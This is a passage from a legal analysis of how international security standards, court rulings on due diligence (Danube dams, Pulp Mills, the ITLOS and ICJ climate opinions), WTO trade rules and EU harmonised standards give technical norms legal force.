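Publicity is harder to use for physical or computer security, because a report that a particular port leaves a gate unguarded could help an attacker get in. Criminals probably already know if a country rarely prosecutes money launderers, so publishing that fact embarrasses the government without helping them much. ICAO warns other governments but not the public, which keeps some of the pressure while limiting the risk.

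### Detail and legal force

| Standard | How detailed is it? | What legal force does it have? | Who checks? | What stays secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISPS Code | Part A: detailed procedures; Part B: fuller guidance | Part A binds through SOLAS; Part B is advisory | Flag states and foreign ports; the European Commission in the EU | Ship and port plans; EU inspection reports |
| IMO cyber guidelines | General | Advisory, but tied to a binding safety duty | Flag states | Companies' own risk assessments |
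| Annex 17 | Moderate; brief on cyber threats | Comply or notify a difference | ICAO auditors and some foreign governments | The detailed manual and full audit reports |
| Amended nuclear convention | Twelve broad principles | Binds its parties | No outside inspector | Threat descriptions and site plans |
| INFCIRC/225 in supply agreements | Detailed | Binds the parties for the material covered | The supplier, when it licenses further exports | Threat descriptions and site plans |
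| Resolution 1540 | None beyond "appropriate effective" | Binds every UN member | A committee that reads reports | Whatever a state leaves out of its report |
| FATF recommendations | Detailed | None | Other governments' assessors | Little; the FATF publishes its reports |

The ISPS Code and the nuclear supply agreements come closest to being both detailed and legally binding. In both, one state can withhold something that another wants, whether entry to a port or fuel for a reactor. The nuclear convention and resolution 1540 cover a state's most sensitive sites, but states gain nothing comparable by complying, and governments agreed only to general duties. The FATF's experience suggests that this kind of leverage matters more than legal form, since a country that needs access to foreign banks will follow detailed rules that are not legally binding.

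Supply agreements apply more narrowly than the other binding texts. A reactor buyer must, under its agreement with the supplier, protect imported fuel to the INFCIRC/225 standard, but the agreement may not cover material the buyer produced itself. A state that builds its whole nuclear industry at home has no supplier, so no supply agreement binds it.

Even the detailed texts rarely specify how strong a defence must be. Part A of the ISPS Code requires a port to assess its weaknesses, write a plan and practise it, but does not set the size of attack the port must withstand. INFCIRC/225 leaves each state to set that level in a secret threat description. An inspector can confirm that a site has an approved plan and follows it, but the government that approved the plan judges the most important question, whether it would stop a capable attacker.

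## How do courts use best practice to define a state's duty of care?

Most security rules that bind states let each government judge how much protection is enough. Where international law also requires due diligence, a court can review that judgment. It must then decide what a careful government would have done, which the law imposing the duty rarely specifies.

Suppose a state licenses a chemical plant beside a river shared with a neighbour, and the plant poisons the fish downstream. Under customary law, the state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to the neighbour's environment, but the duty does not specify a limit on cadmium or a timetable for inspections. Judges therefore tend to compare the state's conduct with what specialists have already written, such as an industry manual or an international body's guidelines. They are poorly qualified to set a limit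 themselves, and accepting whatever the licensing state thought sufficient would make the duty almost meaningless.

In a rule of reference, the treaty's drafters indicate which outside texts matter. Under a bare duty of due diligence, judges must choose the texts themselves and justify holding a state to a text it never accepted. The main rulings, all concerning the environment, are two judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), from 1997 and 2010, and three advisory opinions, from 2011, 2024 and 2025.

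### A dam on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, with a large power station at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a smaller one at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental risks, and later tried to end the treaty. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute scheme, and in October 1992 it began sending 80% to 90% of the river's water through a canal on its own territory. Slovakia took over the dispute when it became a separate state in 1993.

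In *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice ruled against both sides. It held that Hungary was not entitled to abandon the works, that Czechoslovakia was not entitled to put its substitute into operation, and that the 1977 treaty was still in force. Hungary and Slovakia therefore had to negotiate under that treaty over a power station that was already running.

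The treaty's brief environmental articles obliged the parties to protect nature and the river's water quality by means that a joint plan would specify. The ICJ read the articles as imposing continuing duties whose content changes over time, and held that "current standards must be taken into consideration" when evaluating environmental risks. It added that states must give new standards proper weight when they continue old activities as well as when they plan new ones, so Slovakia could not defend a 1977 design by showing that it had met the standards of 1977.

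Hungary also argued that later developments in environmental law prevented it from performing the treaty. The judges thought that those developments affected how the parties should carry out the project, but did not release them from the treaty.

The judgment did not settle the hardest question, which was how much water Slovakia had to release into the old river bed. Much of the environmental impact depended on that amount, but the judges set no figure and named no standard from which to derive one. They told the two governments to look afresh at the power station's effects and agree on a solution. In 1998 Slovakia returned to the ICJ to ask for a further judgment, saying that Hungary was not carrying out the first. The court had treated current standards as something for the parties to consider in their negotiations, and had not ruled against either party for failing to meet one.

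### A pulp mill and an industry manual

The ICJ examined the technical details much more closely in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. In 2005 Uruguay authorised a pulp mill on the bank of the river that forms its border with Argentina. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, describes the mill as one of the largest in the world. Argentina objected strenuously and sued in 2006. The mill began production in November 2007, so the court had data on its discharges by the time of the judgment.

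A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay governs the River Uruguay. Article 41 requires each country to prevent pollution by adopting rules and measures that accord with applicable international agreements and, where relevant, with the guidelines and recommendations of international technical bodies. Argentina argued that the treaty's references to other agreements incorporated several whole conventions, including those on wetlands and persistent organic pollutants. The International Court of Justice disagreed, holding that Article 41 required the countries to regulate in conformity with those agreements but did not make the agreements part of the treaty. The South China Sea arbitrators later read the reference clause in Article 94 of UNCLOS more broadly.

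In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it approves a project that may do significant harm across a border without an environmental impact assessment, a study of the project's likely effects. Argentina also wanted the judges to hold Uruguay to the UN Environment Programme's principles on how to carry out an assessment. The judges accepted that the principles, though not binding, came from an international technical body, so Article 41 obliged each country to take them into account when making its own rules. But the principles call only for a level of detail that fits the project's likely environmental significance, and they list no minimum contents. The judges therefore left each state to decide what an assessment must contain, in light of the project's size and the harm it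 might do.

The judges reasoned that due diligence requires careful consideration of the technology an industrial plant will use, particularly in a polluting industry like pulp. They settled the argument about the mill's technology using a much more specific document, the European Commission's December 2001 reference document on the best available techniques for making pulp and paper. (A best available technique is, roughly, the most effective method of limiting pollution available to an industry at an acceptable cost.) The document had no legal force in South America, but both governments treated it as the industry standard, so the judges did not have to defend their choice.

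The document showed that the mill's basic process already accounted for about 80% of the world's pulp production. The judges then examined the mill's effluent per tonne of pulp and found no evidence that the mill fell short of best available techniques.

The judges also compared the mill's discharges with the legal limits set by the joint river commission, Uruguayan law and the mill's permits. A sample from one day in January 2008 contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated organic compounds, more than twice the permitted 6. The judges did not find a breach, because they saw no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode.

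The International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and the river commission while planning the mills, but had not breached its substantive duties to protect the environment by authorising the mill in dispute. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the central finding, that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. Cariboni thought the clearest lesson of the case was how weak the pollution rules were on the 508 kilometres of river that the two countries share. The river commission had set no water quality limit for phosphorus, one of the main pollutants in dispute.

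The European document therefore helped Uruguay defend itself. Argentina had to prove that Uruguay had been careless, and Uruguay could answer that its mill used the methods specialists recommended.

### Best practice on the seabed

Nauru, a Pacific island state, prompted the 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. It wanted to sponsor a mining company but could not have paid for a serious accident. At its suggestion, the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the international seabed, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS what a sponsoring state must do and when it is liable.

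After holding that the due diligence required of a sponsor rises with risk and knowledge, the Chamber had to deal with a difference between two sets of the Authority's mining regulations. The 2000 set covered the mineral lumps known as polymetallic nodules, and the 2010 set covered the sulphide deposits around volcanic vents. Only the 2010 set required contractors to apply "best environmental practices", so on a strict reading a sponsor of nodule mining could have ignored them.

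The judges rejected that reading. The Authority's member states had adopted a higher standard in 2010, which suggested that scientific advances had convinced them it was needed. Best environmental practices had therefore become part of a sponsoring state's due diligence generally. Unless there was a specific reason not to, the judges would read the older regulations in light of the newer ones, even though the two covered different minerals.

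The Chamber did extend the standard, but less far than it may seem, because the 2010 regulations already bound sulphide miners. It applied a binding standard from one legal regime to a related one, rather than turning a voluntary guideline into a duty. It did not list the practices it had in mind, so a sponsor would have to find those elsewhere.

The Chamber also refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries. If poorer sponsors owed less care, mining companies might set up subsidiaries in those countries to avoid stricter rules, much as shipowners have registered ships in states with lax inspection. But the Chamber accepted that a sponsor's scientific and technical capability affects how it must apply the precautionary approach, which requires action against serious risks before the science is certain. The later climate opinions give more weight to a state's means.

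### What is "necessary" against climate change?

Article 194(1) of UNCLOS obliges states to take all measures "necessary" to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution, using the best practicable means at their disposal and in accordance with their capabilities. ITLOS interpreted this provision in its 2024 opinion. Unlike the reference clauses interpreted in the same opinion, Article 194(1) does not mention outside rules or standards, so the judges had to decide who determines which measures are necessary.

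The judges held that each state initially decides which measures are necessary, but that its decision must meet an objective test. The state has to consider the science, the relevant international rules and standards, and its own means and capabilities.

Some states argued that the best available science determined what the duty required, so a state had to take every measure objectively necessary to keep warming to 1.5°C. Others replied that this would turn a scientific finding into a legal obligation. ITLOS held that science plays a crucial part because it explains the causes and effects of the pollution, but that it does not determine the content of the duty alone. It also held that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction, since states must apply the precautionary approach.

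For international standards, the judges looked mainly to the Paris Agreement, whose temperature goal and timeline for cutting emissions "inform the content" of what is necessary. They also mentioned MARPOL's Annex VI, the volumes of ICAO's Annex 16 that deal with aircraft emissions, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

Several states argued that the Paris Agreement is the specialised treaty on climate change, so a state that complies with it has done all that UNCLOS requires. This argument relied on the principle of *lex specialis*, under which a specific rule displaces a general one. The judges rejected it because the two treaties contain separate obligations and the Paris Agreement does not modify or limit UNCLOS. A state can therefore carry out every commitment under the Paris Agreement and still fail to take all necessary measures against marine pollution.

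The duty remains one of conduct, but the judges called the required diligence "stringent" because of how likely and severe the harm is. Richer states must do more than poorer ones, but a poor state must still do whatever it can and may not use its limited means as an excuse for undue delay. These requirements do not specify how fast a government must cut emissions.

### Non-binding texts as current standards

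A year later, the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025) took up the same subject and gave the fullest judicial account yet of how outside standards shape a duty of care. The relevant passages are about customary law, so they apply to every state, including one that has left the Paris Agreement or never joined it.

The ICJ applied the sentence about current standards from its 1997 Danube judgment to due diligence in climate cases. It also held, as it had not in 1997, that current standards may arise from both binding and non-binding norms. They may appear in treaties and custom, in certain decisions made at conferences of a treaty's parties, and "in recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate".

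That last phrase is probably the most important in any of these rulings for anyone who writes technical standards. In 1997 the ICJ was interpreting two articles of a treaty between neighbours. In 2025 it described a duty that binds every state, and it accepted that even a recommendation can help define that duty. However, the words "as appropriate" leave later judges wide discretion, and the ICJ gave no example of a technical norm that qualifies.

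Other parts of the opinion affect how much a standard can demand of a particular state:

- **Technology.** Where readily available technology can deal with a risk, states are expected to use it. Its cost may be a crucial factor, depending on the state's capabilities, and a state must use it cautiously if it brings risks of its own.
- **Information.** A state has to look for the scientific information it needs to assess a risk. If it lacks the resources to obtain the information or act on it, its failure to take precautions may not count as a lack of diligence.
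- **Capability.** A state with a well-developed economy and sophisticated institutions owes more care than one without them, and the duty becomes more demanding as a country develops.

The ICJ gave states more credit than ITLOS did for following the specialised treaties. It agreed that compliance with the climate treaties does not automatically satisfy the customary duties, but held that full compliance in good faith "suggests" that a state substantially complies with custom as well. Meeting the external standard therefore strengthens a state's case without guaranteeing that it will win.

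A state outside the climate treaties may also satisfy customary law if it cooperates in an equivalent way. If it does not, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to its customary duties. This burden could matter a great deal in a lawsuit. Argentina failed in 2010 largely because it could not prove that Uruguay had been careless, whereas a state outside the climate treaties might have to prove its own diligence. The ICJ attached this burden to treaties that nearly every state has joined, and did not suggest that a state bears the same burden when it ignores a technical guideline.

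### Evidence, interpretation and breach

Judges can do quite different things with an outside standard, and the rulings do not support all of them equally.

The most modest use of best practice is as evidence of what is feasible. An industry manual can show that a technique exists, that it works and that companies can afford it. Like expert testimony, the manual can serve as evidence without having legal status or the state's acceptance. The other side can rebut it, for example by showing that the technique does not suit local conditions. *Pulp Mills* is clear authority for this use, and the 2025 opinion's remarks on readily available technology fit it well.

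An outside text can also help a court interpret a treaty. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". Lawyers call this systemic integration, the idea that states make treaties within a wider legal system and intend them to be read as part of it. ITLOS relied on this provision when it used the climate treaties to interpret UNCLOS, and the ICJ endorsed the same approach in 2025.

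Article 31(3)(c) has limits. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ pointed out that interpreting the river treaty in the light of other rules did not give it jurisdiction over disputes about those other rules. The article also refers to "rules of international law", which an engineering society's manual is not, and it governs the interpretation of treaties. When the duty of care comes from custom, as in the 2025 passage on recommended technical norms, there is no treaty text to interpret, so Article 31(3)(c) cannot be the basis for applying those norms.

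The most ambitious use of a technical standard is as the measure of breach, so that a state breaks the law if it falls below the standard. If courts accepted this, a non-binding standard would in effect become binding on everyone who owes due diligence. No court in these rulings found a state in breach because it had fallen short of a non-binding technical standard. In the Danube case, the parties breached the 1977 treaty itself. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges excused a discharge at twice the legal limit because it might have been a single lapse. The advisory opinions had no defendant to find in breach.

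The South China Sea arbitrators treated violations of the collision regulations as violations of UNCLOS because a reference clause in UNCLOS requires flag states to conform to such rules. Without such a clause, falling short of a standard is only evidence of carelessness, though possibly strong evidence. The state can still answer that it reached the same level of protection another way, or that it lacked the means to do more.

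A claimant's case would be strongest against a rich state that knew of a grave risk, had a cheap and widely used technique available, and did nothing to make its companies use it. The 2025 opinion gives a court ample grounds to find a lack of diligence on those facts. A standard that recommended the technique would help to prove that the state knew of the risk and that the technique was available, but the breach would be the state's failure to take reasonable care.

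### Which outside texts count?

If judges may choose which texts to rely on, governments need a way to predict their choices. The critics of the 2024 opinion argue that ITLOS did not provide one.

Christina Voigt, a specialist in climate law, criticised how ITLOS used the Paris Agreement in *ITLOS and the importance of (getting) external rules (right) in interpreting UNCLOS* (2024), published on Verfassungsblog within days of the tribunal's opinion. The judges relied on the agreement's temperature goal and emissions timeline without explaining why they used only those two elements. The agreement also expects each party's national plan to go further than its last one and to reflect its "highest possible ambition". Voigt argues that these expectations come close to a due diligence standard in their own right, which gave the tribunal good reason to use them when deciding what diligence requires.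 ITLOS held that complying with the Paris Agreement was not enough, but did not identify what else was needed. Voigt asks what more a state has to do if its plans keep improving, reflect its highest ambition and are backed by effective laws.

The ICJ partly addressed this complaint in 2025, when it held that the phrases Voigt had in mind limit a government's discretion over its plan. As Voigt notes in Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), many people had thought each state was free to decide what its plan contained. Because the content is subject to legal limits, the ICJ's view that full compliance suggests substantial compliance with custom makes more sense.

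Rioseco goes through Article 31(3)(c) almost word by word and finds that ITLOS left each of its main terms unexplained.

There is no test for what counts as "relevant", so it is hard to say whether ITLOS chose the right treaties. It used treaties on climate, aviation, shipping and biodiversity, but not the human rights treaties that several participants had urged it to use. Some scholars think the omission was a mistake, and others think the questions did not call for human rights law.

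It is also unclear whether "rules" includes non-binding texts. ITLOS relied on decisions of treaty conferences and standards from international organisations, some of them non-binding, much as it relied on treaties. Campbell McLachlan, who has written a book on systemic integration, thinks the provision excludes soft law, while Richard Gardiner, another authority on treaty interpretation, treats the question as open. Rioseco also warns that governments may become more guarded in negotiating non-binding texts if they learn that a judge may later use them to interpret their treaties.

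The oldest argument is about what "the parties" means. On the strict view, a court may use an outside treaty only if every party to the treaty it is interpreting has also joined the outside one. McLachlan notes that, oddly, the more states join a treaty, the fewer other treaties a court can use to interpret it. On the broader view, only the states in the dispute need to have joined both treaties, although this weakens the link to consent. The broader view is hard to apply to an advisory opinion, which has no disputing parties, and Rioseco thinks ITLOS should have explained its approach.

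Panos Merkouris gives the best reply in *‘Relevant Rules’ as Normative Environment* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). He concedes that ITLOS did not elaborate on its choice of treaties, but he considers the choice clear and principled. He argues that the test is whether an outside rule is relevant, and that overlapping membership is only one sign of relevance. If judges could use only treaties that every UNCLOS party had joined, the absence of Yemen alone, which is a party to UNCLOS but not the Paris Agreement, would stop them from using the Paris Agreement to interpret UNCLOS. They could use it once Yemen joined, but would have to stop if another UNCLOS party then left the agreement.

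The tribunal in *Vattenfall v. Germany*, an investment dispute under the Energy Charter Treaty, had argued the opposite. It feared that the same provision would mean different things for different states, depending on which other treaties each had signed. Merkouris answers that the tribunal's strict view is less stable, because a single government could change a treaty's meaning for everyone by joining or leaving another treaty.

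Merkouris is convincing about the parties, but this reply depends almost entirely on relevance, which ITLOS left undefined. It also does not address non-binding texts, which raise the separate question of what counts as a rule. The ICJ does not always accept such texts readily. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, it declined to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreed interpretation of the whaling treaty.

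Non-binding technical texts are easier to defend as evidence than as law. A court that asks what a careful state would have done can read a guideline for the same reason it hears an engineer, without calling the guideline a rule of international law. The court then has to weigh the text by who wrote it, what they based it on, and how many operators follow it. This has been easy so far because the parties in *Pulp Mills* agreed on the European document, and no participant before ITLOS challenged the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. No ruling explains how to choose between two competing technical texts.

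Rioseco is also uneasy that ITLOS based its "stringent" standard largely on IPCC reports. Governments endorse these reports, but endorsing a scientific finding is not the same as accepting an obligation. That is true, but the legal rule that greater risk calls for greater care was already in the 2011 opinion. The IPCC supplied the facts about how great the risk is, and any duty that varies with risk will depend on facts that no government consented to.

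### How much weight do the rulings carry?

The statements most favorable to outside standards come from advisory opinions, which are not binding, as ITLOS acknowledged in 2024. One of its judges, Kittichaisaree (2024), added in a declaration that an opinion's authority is separate from whether it is binding. Foster (2025) similarly observes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that such opinions often clarify law that is binding. The ICJ has still given great weight to ITLOS's reading of UNCLOS, and it quoted both the 2011 and the 2024 opinions in its account of due diligence.

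An ICJ judgment formally binds only the states in the case, so for other states the legal difference between a judgment and an advisory opinion is smaller than it looks. The practical difference is larger, because judges giving an advisory opinion can call a standard of care stringent without deciding whether a particular government met it. In the one case where the ICJ compared an actual factory with a technical document, it found for the defendant.

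The rulings also all rest on duties to protect the environment, but due diligence applies more widely. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court assessed due diligence case by case, considering factors such as the state's capacity to influence the perpetrators, and did not rely on any technical standard. A claimant in another field, such as the security of AI systems, would have to show that a comparable duty of care exists there before asking a court to use recommended technical norms to define what it requires.

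## What legal force can standards written by private bodies gain?

Governments wrote most of the outside texts discussed so far, through organisations such as the IMO and ICAO, but most information security standards have other authors. ISO publishes many of these standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's members are national standards institutes, one from each member country. Some of these belong to governments, but others, including those of Britain, Germany and the United States, are private organisations. Experts, many of them company employees, draft the standards, and the national institutes vote on them. ISO has no power to make a state follow the result.

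World Trade Organization (WTO) law gives privately written standards some force because it pushes governments to use international standards when they regulate products. EU law goes further and treats some of these standards as part of EU law.

### A duty to start from the international standard

A government can protect its own manufacturers with a technical rule, such as a test that only local kettles are likely to pass. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), annexed to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1994), is meant to prevent this. It uses "technical regulation" for compulsory product rules and "standard" for voluntary ones.

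Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis for" it. This duty also covers standards that are nearly finished. A government may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. Article 2.2 lists national security, health, safety and the environment among the legitimate objectives.

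Under Article 2.5, a regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the listed objectives and is "in accordance with" international standards. Another government can try to rebut the presumption, but a country that copies an ISO test for smoke detectors into its law is much safer from complaints than one that invents its own test.

A companion treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), covers food safety and animal and plant health. It names the bodies whose standards count as international: the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, the World Organisation for Animal Health, and the bodies of the International Plant Protection Convention. All are intergovernmental. The TBT Agreement, which would cover computer equipment, has no such list, so governments can argue about whether a private body's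 standard qualifies.

### How closely must a regulation follow the standard?

The European Communities (now the EU) had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones since the 1980s. In 1995, Codex voted 33 to 29 to adopt standards that treated five of the six hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The United States and Canada challenged the ban the following year. The SPS Agreement requires governments to base their measures on international standards, and the WTO panel that first heard the case interpreted this to mean that the measures must conform to them.

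In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that a measure "based on" a standard must conform to it. The measure need only rest on the standard or have its support. The panel's reading would have made Codex recommendations binding, and the Appellate Body would not lightly assume that states had meant to agree to that. A government could also seek more protection than the standard offers if it had a scientific justification.

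The European Communities still lost, because they had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. They kept the ban anyway, and in 1999 the United States won permission to impose 100% duties on US$116.8 million of European exports and Canada on C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. A government willing to accept such duties on its exports can therefore go a long time without complying with a WTO ruling.

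The Appellate Body applied similar reasoning to the TBT Agreement in a dispute about tinned sardines. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. A 1978 Codex standard also reserved the plain name "sardines" for that species, but let sellers call 20 others "X sardines", where X could be a country or the species' name. Peru exported one of the 20, *Sardinops sagax*, and could not sell it in Europe even as "Peruvian sardines".

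Peru won. The WTO Appellate Body's *European Communities – Trade Description of Sardines* (2002) settled several points about Article 2.4:

- **Old regulations.** The duty applies to regulations already in force, including those that predate the WTO. Otherwise a government could avoid a standard by legislating before it was finished.
- **Consensus.** A standard can count even if the body that wrote it did not adopt it by consensus. The drafters of the TBT Agreement had left out the consensus requirement in ISO's own definition of a standard.
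- **Contradiction.** A standard cannot be the basis of a regulation that contradicts it. The European Communities argued that a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough, but the judges found no support for that in the treaty.
- **Selection.** A government must consider every part of the standard that bears on the disputed rule. The European Communities had followed the part about *Sardina pilchardus* and ignored the part about the other species.
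- **Proof.** The complaining government must show that the standard would be effective and appropriate for the regulating government's own aims. Peru managed this, partly because the evidence did not show that European consumers associated the word "sardines" only with *Sardina pilchardus*.

The judges said that the relationship must be "very strong and very close", but declined to define how close when there is no contradiction. A government therefore cannot satisfy Article 2.4 merely by reading the standard, though that might satisfy a duty to take it into account.

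The rule on proof would matter a great deal in a dispute about security. A complaining government would have to prove that an ISO standard protects well enough against the attackers another country fears, even though that country might keep its assessment of them secret. The Appellate Body thought complainants could get enough information because Article 2.5 obliges a government to explain its regulations on request. That is plausible in a dispute about fish labels, but the TBT Agreement lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

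### Which bodies write international standards?

In 2012 the Appellate Body had to decide whether a standard was international, in a dispute over the "dolphin-safe" label on tins of tuna in the United States. In *Tuna–Dolphin II*, Crowley and Howse describe the label as private and voluntary, but monitored and enforced by the US government. Mexico's fleet could not easily meet the American conditions for the label. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition of "dolphin-safe" in a regional dolphin conservation treaty that both countries had joined.

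The panel accepted that the regional definition was an international standard. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna* (2012) reversed that finding because an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. New countries could join the dolphin treaty only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them, so the treaty did not qualify. The United States therefore won on Article 2.4, though it lost on a separate claim that its labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.

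ISO passes this test easily, because the "relevant bodies" do not have to be governments and any country's standards institute can apply to join. A group of a few governments with advanced AI industries would fail if others could join only by invitation, and an industry association that admitted only its founding companies would also fail, however good their standards were.

To decide what openness requires, the Appellate Body relied on six principles that the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade had adopted in 2000:

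- **Transparency.** Anyone with an interest can easily find out what the body is working on, and has enough time to comment on drafts.
- **Openness.** Membership is open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, at every stage of the work.
- **Impartiality and consensus.** The process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
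- **Effectiveness and relevance.** Standards respond to real regulatory and market needs and do not distort competition. Where possible, they specify how a product must perform rather than how to design it.
- **Coherence.** Bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's standards.
- **Development dimension.** Developing countries get practical help to take part.

The Appellate Body treated the committee's decision as a later agreement between WTO members about what their treaty means, even though the decision did not amend the treaty. This gave the decision legal weight that its drafters may not have expected. Governments have also put the decision's principles into other treaties. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, looked for the principles in 260 regional trade agreements and called the decision arguably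 the most important the committee had taken in more than 20 years.

There is still disagreement about whether standards from private bodies outside the ISO system count as international. Weiss (2016) reads the principles to mean that this depends on the process used to write a standard, not on which body wrote it. That reading would benefit ASTM, the American standards body that published the article, by putting its standards on the same footing as ISO's. It fits the wording of the principles well, but the 2012 ruling also requires open membership, so a body with a fair process still has to show that institutes from every WTO member could join.

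WTO law regulates private standards bodies only indirectly. Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* explains that a government must ensure that its central standards body follows a Code of Good Practice, but need only take "such reasonable measures as may be available" to ensure that non-governmental bodies do. This second duty is an obligation of conduct, much like that of a state that sponsors a mining company.

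### What trade law leaves to governments

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement applies "where technical regulations are required", and each government decides whether it needs a regulation. A country with no law on the security of internet routers does not breach the Agreement, even if ISO has a standard for them.

Complaints also tend to be about foreign rules that are stricter than the international standard or different from it, because exporters lose sales under such rules and ask their governments to object. Weak foreign rules seldom hurt exporters. In practice, then, the duty works more like the ceiling in Article 21(2) of UNCLOS than like a minimum, although a government can set a stricter rule if the international standard would not meet its objective.

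The TBT Agreement covers products and how they are made, but not services. It would cover a rule on the encryption chips in imported servers, but probably not a rule on how a company guards the servers in its own data centre, since that rule does not regulate anything the company sells. International standards have a weaker role under the WTO's treaty on services. They are used to help judge whether a country's licensing and technical requirements are reasonable, but only if that country applies the standards itself.

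The WTO's main treaty on goods also has a security exception, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A panel held in 2019 that it could review whether those circumstances existed, while the United States insists that each government decides for itself. It is unsettled how far this exception covers the TBT Agreement, which recognises essential security interests in its preamble. Enforcement has also weakened because the Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Several losing governments have since held up panel rulings by appealing to it.

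### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU gives private standards a stronger legal effect. Since 1985 it has often legislated only the "essential requirements" for a type of product (for example, that a toy must not poison a child) and left the detail to harmonised standards. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the procedure. The European Commission asks one of three European standards organisations to write the standard. If the standard meets the legal requirements, the Commission publishes a reference to it, though not the text, in the EU's *Official Journal*. A product that complies with the standard is then presumed to meet the essential requirements. The EU's AI Act uses the same mechanism.

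Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove in another way that its product is safe. The largest of the three organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), has national standards institutes as members, like ISO. CEN often adopts ISO's texts, so an ISO standard can gain legal effects in the EU through CEN.

The leading case on those effects concerned a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, which James Elliott Construction built using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. It sued Irish Asphalt, and in 2011 the Irish High Court found that the rock contained pyrite, which had caused the damage, and did not meet the Irish version of a CEN standard, in particular on sulphur. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court whether the EU court had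 the power to interpret a text written by a private organisation.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised technical standard written by a private body, because the standard "forms part of EU law". The Court relied on the standard's legal effect. Products that comply with it are presumed to meet the requirements of the relevant EU directive and may therefore circulate throughout the EU, and governments may not add requirements of their own. The Court had ruled against Germany two years earlier for doing so. Manufacturers could prove conformity by other means, but this did not change the Court's conclusion. Nor did the standard's private authorship, since the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the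 Commission published its reference.

That reasoning excludes most private standards. A text that ISO or CEN writes on its own initiative does not become part of EU law merely by being good or widely used.

The judgment also limited the legal effect of harmonised standards. Because the standard regulated access to the market, not contracts between companies, the Irish courts did not have to use its test methods to decide whether the rock met the contract. They could also find the rock unfit for sale under Irish law without applying the EU presumption.

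Lawyers disagreed about how much the Court had decided. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that "part of EU law" concerns only the Court's power to interpret standards and has no wider consequences. That reading was reasonable for a case about jurisdiction, but it became hard to defend in 2024, when the Court relied on standards being part of EU law to decide who may read them.

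### Law behind a paywall

Standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and sell them, and many ISO standards cost more than 100 Swiss francs. Charging for a voluntary industry document is normal, but it is harder to justify once the document has legal effects. A small company may have to pay to find out how to comply with the law, and a parent or journalist may have to pay to check whether a toy meets the rules.

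Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland are non-profit organisations that campaign for access to public information. In 2018 they asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products such as jewellery. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

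The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024. EU law on access to documents protects commercial interests, including copyright, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the judges found one here. Harmonised standards are part of EU law, and under the rule of law people must be able to read the rules that define their rights and duties, or that let them check whether a product complies.

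The ruling concerned only the right to see, on request, four documents held by the Commission, and the Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted at all. BEAMA, a British trade association for electrical manufacturers, expected the ruling to apply in practice to every harmonised standard cited in the *Official Journal* (*European Court of Justice Judgment on Free Standards*, 2024). Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the EU must now publish these standards without waiting for a request. That would follow from the Court's reasoning, since people do not normally have to apply to read a law, but the Court did not order it.

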